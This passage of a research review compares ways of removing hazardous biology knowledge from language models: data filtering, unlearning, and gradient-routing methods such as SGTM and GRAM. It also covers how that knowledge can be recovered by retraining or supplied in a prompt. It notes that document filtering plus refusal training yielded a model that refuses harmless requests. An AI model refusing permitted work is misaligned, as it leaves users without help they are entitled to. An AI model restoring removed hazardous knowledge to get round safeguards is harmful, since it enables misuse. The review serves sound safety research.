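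This measure leaves out virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with WMDP biology. The exclusion is defensible, since a working filter should lower scores on any test of the material it targets. But the benign measure then covers the biology that filtering is least likely to damage. Cell division and photosynthesis appear on so many web pages that a filter removing 8% of documents leaves plenty of them. A technique for growing a harmless virus might appear in a few dozen papers, most of which the blocklist would catch.

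O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that filtering had little effect on most benchmarks, and took this as a sign that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. They are probably right about textbook biology, but their tests can't support the same conclusion for specialised virology or gene therapy. They also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

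Another of their experiments is more reassuring. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the WMDP biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but with it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering had evidently left them able to read and use a biology paper, so a researcher or an attacker could make up for some of the missing knowledge by supplying the right papers.

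### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest models had 1.8 billion weights and learned from educational web pages. They trained only these models further to answer multiple-choice questions and to chat, because smaller ones did too badly on the tests to show any effect.

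The filtered models scored around chance on medical questions from Indian entrance exams and the US licensing exam. Models trained with token filtering did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on MMLU's biology questions. Filtering had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or in non-science subjects. Models trained with document filtering kept more medical knowledge than those trained with token filtering and scored about the same on the benign subjects.

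The models' written answers showed the loss of medical knowledge more clearly. Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. Token filtering made the replies 10 to 20 times less correct and three or four times less relevant and coherent. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The same models handled ordinary non-medical requests without major trouble.

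This is the clearest separation in the three experiments, but it depends partly on what Rathi and Radford counted as medicine. They included MMLU's virology, medical genetics and anatomy questions, so they treated worse performance on those as a success. Their other biology measure was the model's loss on papers from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post new research. They first removed the medical papers, then the individual medical tokens in the rest, which left the biology that overlaps least with medicine. Research on how viruses cause disease falls mostly in the part they removed.

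Virology is therefore not among the benign subjects in either this study or the one by O'Brien and colleagues. It was also the subject most damaged in the tests of unlearning. Filtering may well damage it less than RMU did, but neither study compares the two.

Rathi and Radford also found that document filtering left a model less able to learn which questions to refuse, a kind of damage that knowledge tests don't detect. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, as a developer might want a filtered model to do with questions about weapons. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A developer who filtered whole documents and then added refusal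 training could therefore produce a model that refuses harmless requests.

Filtering also made it harder for models to distinguish between branches of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can recognise that text is unlike its training data, but not what kind of text it is. If so, a developer couldn't easily teach a filtered model to refuse questions about one branch of virology and attempt questions about another.

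### Why Anthropic turned to other safeguards

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted the main argument for filtering, that a model with little dangerous knowledge can't help much even after a jailbreak or the theft of its weights. But when Anthropic removed only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, the models' abilities changed relatively little.

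Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The resulting models would have been much less useful for science, and Wei wasn't convinced that the reduction in risk was worth that loss. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak.

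Kyle O'Brien, speaking only for himself, replied that accounts like this are useful but that Wei had left out what outsiders would need to judge it:

- how much adjacent knowledge the models lost for a given reduction in dangerous ability, compared with an unfiltered model
- whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages
- whether it tried to repair the damage with further training on safe data
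- whether it replaced the filtered documents with benign ones on related subjects
- whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts
- whether Anthropic ran the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

O'Brien considers it especially important to replace the flagged documents. He said that in his project, replacing them with extra general biology material prevented most of the loss of benign knowledge.

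This is plausible, but the published evidence for it is indirect. The weak filter put documents that the classifier had cleared back into the final phase of training, and the resulting model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the model trained with the strong filter. But the weak filter also removed fewer documents, and none of the models that EleutherAI released isolates the effect of replacement. Extra general biology can't restore a specialised fact if the filter has removed every paper that contains it.

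Wei and O'Brien disagree less than it seems, because they were judging different things. Wei was concerned with whether a commercial model, possibly with access to tools, could still help someone make a weapon. O'Brien's evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of much smaller models that had no tools and, according to EleutherAI, do not follow users' instructions. A filter could bring a small model's WMDP score close to chance and still leave a far more capable model useful to an attacker.

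The two accounts can even describe the same result. Chen and colleagues found a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which could easily count as relatively small, but it is also a third of the model's above-chance score, which sounds substantial.

The extra-weak filter is probably the best public test of narrow filtering. It removed about 1% of the documents in the main phase and 2% in the final phase. The model lost 28% of its above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions and 61% when the options were hidden, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. The filter had a larger effect than Wei's account would suggest, but the classifier targeted the expert virology in WMDP, which is much broader than text directly about weapons, so "narrow" means something different in the two cases.

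No published figures support Wei's most important claim, that effective filtering would sacrifice a great deal of ordinary science. The public experiments don't refute it either, because they mostly tested biology that isn't closely related to the knowledge being removed. O'Brien agrees that it will be hard to remove knowledge precisely with simple filtering. In autumn 2026 he also wrote that his paper may have been too optimistic about filtering, but he was worried that attackers can retrain a filtered model or put the missing information in a prompt, rather than about damage to science.

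### What developers say about their own models

Most leading developers use at least basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o in its 2025 open-weight model, according to company documentation quoted by Fortune. OpenAI had therefore already applied this screening to a model with a very large number of users, including scientists.

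In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had described its filtering methods, how much data it removed or how filtering affected the model's abilities. A researcher told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they fear copyright claims. Without this information, a virologist who gets a poor answer from a commercial model can't tell whether filtering is to blame.

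Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a partial exception. O'Brien and colleagues cite its system card, Anthropic's report on the model and its safety tests, as one of several that mention filtering harmful content from the training data. Anthropic still released the model under stricter safeguards because it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific background make or obtain weapons. Whatever filtering the company did was not enough to rule out this risk, which fits Wei's account, although it is unclear whether Anthropic had expected filtering alone to be sufficient.

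In its more recent work on gradient routing, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument". The complaint is mainly about the cost of training a separate model for each group of users, not about measured damage to chemistry or biology.

Developers of open-weight models have more reason to accept some damage, because they can't screen the conversations of people who run the model on their own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has said it filtered training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro as part of an effort to curb the model's hacking ability. Filtering out hacking knowledge risks also removing what programmers need to find and fix flaws in their own software.

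## Overlap inside the network and training methods that reduce it

Unlearning may do more damage when a network stores benign and hazardous knowledge in overlapping ways. Two forms of gradient routing, Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM, are designed to reduce this overlap during training.

### How two subjects come to share weights

Each neuron in a language model produces one number per token, and few neurons respond to only one subject. The network represents most things as directions, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model has to represent far more things than that, so it uses directions that partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

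A made-up layer with two neurons shows why overlap matters for unlearning. Suppose a hazardous topic produces the activity (1, 0) and a benign topic produces (0.8, 0.6). Unlearning changes the weights applied to this layer's output so that the response to the hazardous topic falls by 10. The simplest way to do this is to lower the first neuron's weight by 10, but this unintentionally lowers the response to the benign topic by 8. If the benign topic had produced (0, 1), its response would not have changed.

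A different update, which subtracts 10 times the first number and adds 13.3 times the second, lowers the hazardous response by 10 and leaves the benign one unchanged. But unlearning favors this update only if the retain set contains the benign topic, and the larger change to the weights may disturb other topics more.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for this effect in Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They searched for pairs of entities, such as people, places and medical terms, whose representations almost coincided in at least one layer. They unlearned one member of each pair and tested the model on the other, using another language model to grade the answers from 0 to 1. The average score on the overlapping entities fell by 0.331, compared with 0.052 when they unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities.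 The model may not have forgotten the same amount in both cases, so part of the gap could have another cause.

The overlapping entities did not have to be related in meaning, so unlearning may damage subjects that a virologist might not think to put in a retain set. Related subjects are still at particular risk. In *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models learn facts about invented authors and then unlearn those about some of them, answers about the other invented authors got worse faster than answers about real authors.

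### The Variance Entanglement Score

To study overlap, researchers need a way to measure it. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed what is now called the Variance Entanglement Score (VES). It compares how spread out the forget set and the retain set are with how far apart they lie:

VES = [average of ‖φ_r − μ_R‖² + average of ‖φ_f − μ_F‖²] / [½ × (‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)]

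Here φ_r and φ_f are the lists of numbers the network produces near its final layer for one retain example and one forget example. μ_R and μ_F are the averages of these lists over the retain set and the forget set, and μ is the average over both sets together. The numerator is the spread within the two sets, and the denominator is the distance between them. A higher score means more entanglement.

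Suppose the network produces a single number for each text. Two retain texts give 0 and 2, and two forget texts give 4 and 6. Each set has a spread of 1, so the top of the fraction is 1 + 1 = 2. The averages are 1 and 5, each 2 away from the overall average of 3, so the bottom is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4 and the score is 0.5. If the forget texts gave 1 and 3 instead, the spreads would stay the same, but each set's average would be only 0.5 from the overall average. The bottom would fall to 0.25 and the score would rise to 8.

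Zhao and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers. They made forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method they tried did worse as entanglement rose. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a wrong label spreads to any retained image that the network represents in nearly the same way.

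However, Zhao and colleagues varied entanglement by choosing different images to forget, so some other difference between the images could have made unlearning easier or harder. For example, they found that memorised images were harder to unlearn, whatever their overlap with the rest.

### Which facts survive unlearning

Overlap also helps to predict which of the targeted facts a model still gives away after unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, introduced a framework called SKEB to study this. They estimated entanglement from source texts instead of the network's activity. For the Harry Potter books and for Wikipedia articles on US senators, they drew a graph that links any two entities the text mentions together. They then scored each question by the entities it names:

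score = sum over named entities of (times named × 0.85^distance)

An entity's distance is the number of links between it and the nearest of the subject's most prominent entities. For example, a question that names one main character and one character two links away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Shah and colleagues put 1,200 prompts on each subject to four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. What happened next depended on the unlearning method:

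| Condition | Correlation between entanglement and correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP, which trains the model to give generic answers | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL, which raises the loss on the target facts and penalises other changes | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The well-connected facts were still the most likely to leak after WHP, but after GA+KL they were the most likely to disappear, and the model was more likely to make something up in their place. Shah and colleagues think that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so GA+KL changes those weights repeatedly.

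They also rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score while asking for the same fact. Raising it increased correct answers after WHP from 11% to 69% and reduced them after GA+KL from 13% to 4%. They take this as evidence of a causal link. But they raised the score by naming more entities in the prompt, which also gives the model more clues. The experiment therefore shows the effect of wording more clearly than any effect of how the network stores the fact.

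Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the reversal. Prompts that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official...") had the highest average entanglement scores, so after GA+KL they should have drawn fewer correct answers than plain questions. Instead, they drew 5 to 17 percentage points more in every model. The correlations after unlearning are also weak, since even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

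Still, a statistical model that combined the score with the unlearning method, model size, subject and phrasing could predict with 78% accuracy which held-out prompts would get a correct answer. It worked less well on a subject it had not seen. A developer could use these predictions to decide which facts to check first after unlearning. They would be less useful for predicting collateral damage, because Shah and colleagues measured connections within the target subject, not between that subject and benign science.

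### Selective Gradient Masking

All of these studies worked with networks that were already trained, whereas gradient routing changes how the network forms during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a stricter version of the method proposed in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

SGTM first reserves a small part of the network for the target subject. In their main experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token separately. The training program then treats three kinds of text differently:

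| Text | When the model predicts | When the program updates weights | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Uses the whole network | Sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as benign | Sets the reserved weights to zero | Updates normally | Unreserved only |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | Updates normally | All |

The rule for benign text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes whatever they had learned.

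The original form of gradient routing blocked the error signal on its way back through the network. This distorted the updates to other weights and still let some target knowledge into those weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and discards the unwanted ones just before the update.

When a classifier misses text containing target knowledge, that text stays unlabelled and can update every weight. In practice, most of its target knowledge still ends up in the reserved part of the network, an effect called absorption. Once labelled text has made the reserved weights good at the target subject, the network relies on them whenever that subject comes up, so the corrections from unlabelled target text fall mainly on those weights too.

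Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak into the rest of the network was therefore equivalent to training on less than 1% of the unlabelled text, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model train on all of it.

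Relative to their size, the reserved weights changed much more in response to unlabelled Spanish text than to English text. In the remaining weights, the difference between the languages was small, so the size of the updates doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

Spanish and English are easy to separate because they share few words. Weapons-relevant virology uses nearly the same vocabulary as vaccine research, so absorption could send unlabelled vaccine papers into the reserved part as well. The Wikipedia experiment is a better guide to this case because its subjects overlap more.

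### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed every article that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and environment, because these often contain some biology.

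They express the results as a compute penalty, which is easier to interpret than a raw loss. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else, since a high penalty elsewhere means the method has damaged knowledge the model should keep.

| Method | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
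|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

SGTM had a penalty of about 6% on general subjects, although one part of the paper's analysis gives 5%. The filters improved general knowledge because the training program replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM gives a better trade-off than either filter, meaning that among models with the same loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the SGTM model had the highest loss on biology. For this comparison they used filtered models from partway through training. A developer would release the finished models, and the choice between those is less clear. The finished weak-filter model retained far more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the SGTM model, with a penalty of 7% compared with 38%. But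 SGTM left less biology knowledge, worth about 1% of the original computation, compared with 4 or 5% for the filters.

For a developer worried about losing adjacent science, the weak filter would therefore be the better choice, unless the last bit of biology it leaves in is dangerous, which it might be if a few missed documents could teach a larger model something hazardous. SGTM is designed for that case. In the bilingual experiment, it removed more knowledge of the target language than filtering did whenever the classifier missed any target text, but the resulting model usually did worse on the benign language.

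Some loss in medicine and chemistry is also unavoidable. Even the weak filter, which removed no articles labelled as medicine or chemistry, did some harm there, because learning biology helps a model predict medical text.

SGTM can also yield a second model for trusted users, which keeps the reserved weights. In the main experiment, this model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before deletion, because the small reserved part had to learn the subject almost alone. Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser version, with 256 reserved units per layer and some shared weights that biology text could also update. Before deletion, the penalty on biology was 30% and the model's knowledge of related subjects was almost intact. After deletion, the penalty on biology was 88%. Letting biology use more of the network made the trusted model more capable but left more biology in the public one.

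These models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so all the results measure how well they predict text. SGTM withstood retraining about as well as filtering did. But the experiment removed biology as a whole, and nobody has yet used the method to separate hazardous biology from the rest of the subject.

### Six models with different amounts of overlap

SGTM also let researchers test whether overlap inside a network causes collateral damage. Earlier studies had varied the forget set or the unlearning method, but not the network. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied how they trained the model.

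They trained six models with 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia text, again with biology as the target. They used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and trained normally before that. They never deleted the reserved weights because they wanted SGTM only to separate biology from other subjects.

To check that it had done so, they recorded each model's final-layer activity on 1,024 examples and measured the distance between subjects using the VES and two other metrics. Biology moved farther from general subjects on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into a more entangled group and a less entangled group.

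General and adjacent subjects also separated from each other, although SGTM treated them alike. This separation was a quarter to a third as large as the one between biology and general subjects. Absorption may explain it, because articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology text, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on general text.
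- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on general text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- RMU scrambles the model's activity on biology text.

None of the methods trained on text from adjacent fields such as medicine or chemistry, so none directly protected the model's knowledge of them. The comparison below uses each model at the point where its loss on biology had risen by 0.4, so that the amount of forgetting is equal.

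| Unlearning method | Damage to general subjects, most entangled model compared with least entangled | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear pattern |

The evidence is strongest for WGA, where the damage followed the same order on general and adjacent subjects and the models split into the same two groups as in the overlap measurements. The WDR results suggest the same pattern, but their error ranges overlap even for general subjects. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. One of the more entangled models, with 20% SGTM steps, also did about as well under RMU as the less entangled ones.

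Wybitul and colleagues call this direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, but they acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. A different training procedure may also change other properties of a network. For example, SGTM concentrates biology in a small set of weights, and unlearning may do less damage simply because it has fewer weights to change.

Another possible explanation is that the models had learned different amounts of biology before unlearning began. The model with 100% SGTM steps used the same settings as the one in which Shilov and colleagues found an 85% penalty on biology before deletion. It had probably learned much less biology, so a rise of 0.4 in its loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting as in the other models. The researchers also trained only one model at each level, although they repeated every unlearning run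 five times.

Even so, the effect went in the same direction under three quite different methods, and it matches what the earlier studies found by other means. Overlap inside the network is probably a cause of collateral damage, and a developer can reduce the overlap without knowing which unlearning method will be used later. The size of the benefit is much less certain, particularly for adjacent science, where only one of the three methods showed a clear gain.

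### A removable module for each field

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is the version of gradient routing that Roland and colleagues, mostly at the research company AE Studio, developed with Anthropic. SGTM reserves part of each existing layer for one subject, while GRAM adds a module to every layer for each field. The output of a layer's main processing step is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + ...

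where h is the input and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. Deleting a module is the same as setting its m to 0 permanently.

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four fields:

- virology, from a collection of biomedical papers
- cybersecurity
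- nuclear physics
- code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised or private code.

About half of the virology batches updated both the shared weights and the virology module. For one in five batches of general text, the program switched on a random module so that the shared weights would work equally well with or without that module.

Both settings involve a compromise, which Roland and colleagues measured in smaller models trained on children's stories. They used a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of the compute penalty. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model, and 0.5 means that it predicts the subject as well as an ordinary model halfway through training. Models whose shared weights were always updated by text on the sensitive topics did better on all three groups of topics than models whose shared weights were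 never updated by it. The ratio was 0.97 instead of 0.90 for general stories, 1.04 instead of 0.88 for topics whose module was on, and 0.89 instead of 0.69 for topics whose module was off, which the model was supposed to lose.

Training the core with random modules switched on also caused problems when a module was active for every batch of general text. The core came to depend on it, and the ratio for general stories fell to 0.79 after all the modules were removed.

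With moderate settings, GRAM came close to filtering on the story topics:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering, with a separate model for each version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Filtering did no better than the ratio of 0.77 on removed topics, so that ratio alone doesn't show that removal failed. Predicting a story about aliens depends largely on general English, which a model learns from other stories.

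The results on the four real fields were similar. GRAM removed each field about as well as filtering did, and Anthropic reports that deleting modules did not degrade general performance. In a single run of a model with 200 million weights and improved training code, the ratio was 0.99 for general text and 0.69 for the removed fields.

Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model with separately filtered models. One version had no modules, and the other four had one module each. The claim of sixteen versions depends on the modules also working in combination. In their tests, virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. LoRA adapters, small add-ons trained after a filtered model is finished, matched GRAM when used one at a time but interfered with one another when combined.

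GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When half of the training text had no label, it scored 0.60 on the removed fields, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, though it did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99 for filtering). Absorption is the likely reason GRAM worked better, but Roland and colleagues have not tested that directly. They also removed labels at random in this test, whereas real classifiers make systematic mistakes and tend to fail on the borderline papers that matter most in virology.

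None of this shows how deleting the virology module affects adjacent science. The test of general performance used educational web pages, code and a sample of scientific papers from arXiv, which has relatively little biology. Roland and colleagues report no separate score for immunology or molecular biology, the subjects that the deletion is most likely to harm. The module also learned from virology papers of every kind, so deleting it removes knowledge of vaccine research along with anything dangerous. GRAM separates virology from other fields, which is much easier than separating hazardous from benign virology.

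A finer division is possible in principle. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives every source document its own random selection of neurons from a shared pool. When the developer switches off the neurons for one Wikipedia article, the model mostly loses facts that appeared only in that article and keeps facts that other articles also contain. Switching off the neurons for a hazardous paper would likewise preserve benign knowledge that other documents also contain. But a hazardous fact that appears in several papers would also survive, unless the developer found all of those papers and switched off their neurons.

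Roland and colleagues warn that some benign capabilities may be impossible to separate from hazardous ones. If the virology module is trained on research about how viral vectors avoid a patient's immunity, gene therapists lose that knowledge when the module is removed. Training the core on that research instead would leave the knowledge available to every user.

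## Whether removal can be both narrow and robust

A model that has lost only a thin slice of virology still has most of what it needs to learn that slice again. This suggests that narrow removal can't also be robust. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone can restore the target knowledge, either by retraining the model on it or by having the model infer it from what remains.
2. The closer the remaining knowledge is to the target, the less this costs.
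3. Robust removal must therefore take adjacent knowledge as well.

If this argument is right, better engineering can't eliminate collateral damage, because the damage is what makes removal last. Strong evidence supports the first premise, but little supports the second, and the conclusion holds only in a milder form.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Knowledge can return after unlearning either because it was only suppressed and is still in the weights, or because it was erased and the model learns it again. The trade-off argument is about relearning erased knowledge, but in most failures of unlearning the knowledge was only suppressed.

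O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on general Wikipedia text. The model unlearned with circuit breaking soon recovered its hazardous biology knowledge, while the scores of the models trained on filtered data did not improve. General Wikipedia text contains little expert virology, so the unlearned model must still have had the knowledge. Its quick recovery therefore doesn't show whether the removal was too narrow.

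A model can behave as if it had never seen the target knowledge and still contain it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes an experiment with a reference model that had learned English and Korean and an "oracle" model that had learned only English. The researchers trained the reference model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable, then trained both on Korean. The reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. But when the researchers trained a new network with random weights to copy the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

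A model can also work out a removed fact from other facts it still knows. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is in. They tested six unlearning methods on three models, with questions that combine facts in six logical patterns. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 64% of its accuracy on questions that chain two facts, but 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false conclusion. No method combined thorough forgetting, robustness and intact reasoning.

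### How much retraining restores the target

The fairest way to compare methods is to measure how much retraining it takes to restore the target knowledge. The table covers three experiments with different models and targets, so the figures are comparable only within each experiment.

| Experiment | Target | Method | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | Biology on Wikipedia | RMU | 13 million tokens |
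| | | Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| | | Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| | | SGTM | 92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Expert biology in WMDP | Document filtering | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | Document filtering | 1.5 times as much as RMU |
| | | Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times as much as RMU |
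| | | Token filtering, removal | 13 times as much as RMU |

Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The token counts include only the biology. Their Wikipedia collection had about 137 million biology tokens, so the RMU model needed roughly a tenth of that amount, and the other three needed about two-thirds. A removal method can't do much better than two-thirds, because any model can learn biology when given most of the biology text it missed.

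Comparing the two filters is the most direct test of whether nearby knowledge makes relearning faster. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which disproportionately damaged the model's knowledge of those subjects. Relearning biology then took 350 steps instead of 325, an increase of 8%. This fits the idea that nearby knowledge speeds relearning, but the difference is tiny. If the gain were always this small, a developer could preserve knowledge of medicine and chemistry and lose almost no robustness.

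This result may not generalise. Half of the retraining text was not biology, so it could have taught the strictly filtered model some of the medicine and chemistry it lacked, hiding part of the benefit of removing those subjects. All the reported step counts are multiples of 25, so the gap may be a single measurement interval. The experiment also removed biology as a whole. A model that has lost only weapons-relevant virology still has ordinary virology, which is much closer to the removed material than medicine is to biology. The trade-off could be steeper in that case, but nobody has measured it.

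SGTM matched the strict filter with less damage to medicine and chemistry, which is also evidence against a steep trade-off. But SGTM leaves a model slightly worse in general, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that it was only as good at general text as the SGTM model. The two models then recovered at about the same rate in the later stages of relearning. SGTM's apparent advantage over the weak filter may therefore have little to do with how it stores biology.

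O'Brien and colleagues used a larger model and a target closer to the real concern. They retrained their filtered models on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps, or two passes through the papers. The models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Still, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the 300 million tokens they used are "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

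They think the main obstacle to retraining a model to recover the removed knowledge may be data. Collecting good retraining text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and hazardous text would be harder to obtain than the WMDP papers. This protection is weakest for information that is already public, which much of it is.

Their experiment doesn't test whether narrow removal lasts. Both of their main filters used a broad blocklist in the main phase of training, and most of the documents it removed were probably harmless. The tests were also multiple-choice questions about facts, which may not show whether a retrained model could help with a practical task.

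Rathi and Radford provide better evidence that precision and robustness can go together. Removing individual medical tokens is more precise than removing whole documents, yet it took almost nine times as much retraining to undo. The token filter had also removed more medical knowledge, so the extra robustness probably came from thoroughness. A thorough filter can still be narrow if it catches nearly all of the target and little else. But medicine has a clearer boundary than dual-use virology, and Rathi and Radford measured recovery only by how well the models predicted medical papers.

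They also found a much smaller difference between document filtering and RMU than Shilov and colleagues did, 1.5 times compared with about 7. This may be because a document filter leaves medical fragments scattered through other texts. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that a method's advantage on one subject will carry over to another.

Anthropic reports that GRAM, the version of gradient routing with removable modules, resisted relearning about as well as data filtering did, while a little retraining restored what an unlearning method had suppressed. The tests measured only next-token prediction, and the modules covered whole fields, so the results don't show how well the removal of a narrower module would withstand retraining.

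Syntax, the way sentences are built, may matter more than closeness in subject in making relearning easy. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies it as the reason that harmless text can bring unlearned knowledge back. If so, removing adjacent virology would do little to prevent this kind of recovery. But this explanation concerns unlearned models, which probably still contain the knowledge, so it may not apply to filtered ones.

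### How much adjacent knowledge has to go

If robust removal must take adjacent knowledge, we still need to know how much. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) worked this out for a case where the rules of inference are exact. Suppose we want to remove the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child from a model. If the model retains the facts that Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can deduce the missing fact. "Deep" unlearning therefore requires removing enough other facts that the target can't be deduced from those that remain.

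Wu and colleagues look for minimal sets of facts to remove. A set is minimal if removing all its facts blocks every deduction of the target, but restoring any one of them would make a deduction possible again. In the example, the developer has to remove the target and only one of the two supporting facts. For more than half of the facts in their test, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, so a developer could choose the set whose loss would matter least. In this setting, robust removal has to remove some adjacent knowledge but not all of it.

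Existing methods fell far short of this ideal. Wu and colleagues tested four methods on four models, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. They measured recall, the share of a minimal set that the method removed, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage, but they either left enough other facts to deduce it or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

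Newer work tries to find and cut only the facts that support the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) does this by tracing backwards from the target to the premises that would allow someone to reconstruct it. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports what its own version costs on GPT-2 Medium, a small model, using facts about invented authors:

| Method | Leakage of the target | Perplexity on retained text |
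|---|---|---|
| SELU | 92.9% | 1.3 |
| The paper's graph method | 46.8% | 3.3 |
| GRU | 38.1% | 79.1 |

The graph method halves the leakage compared with SELU, but its perplexity on the text the model should keep is two and a half times as high. GRU reduces leakage a little further but ruins the model. The trade-off between reducing leakage and preserving the model is real, but how steep it is clearly depends on the method.

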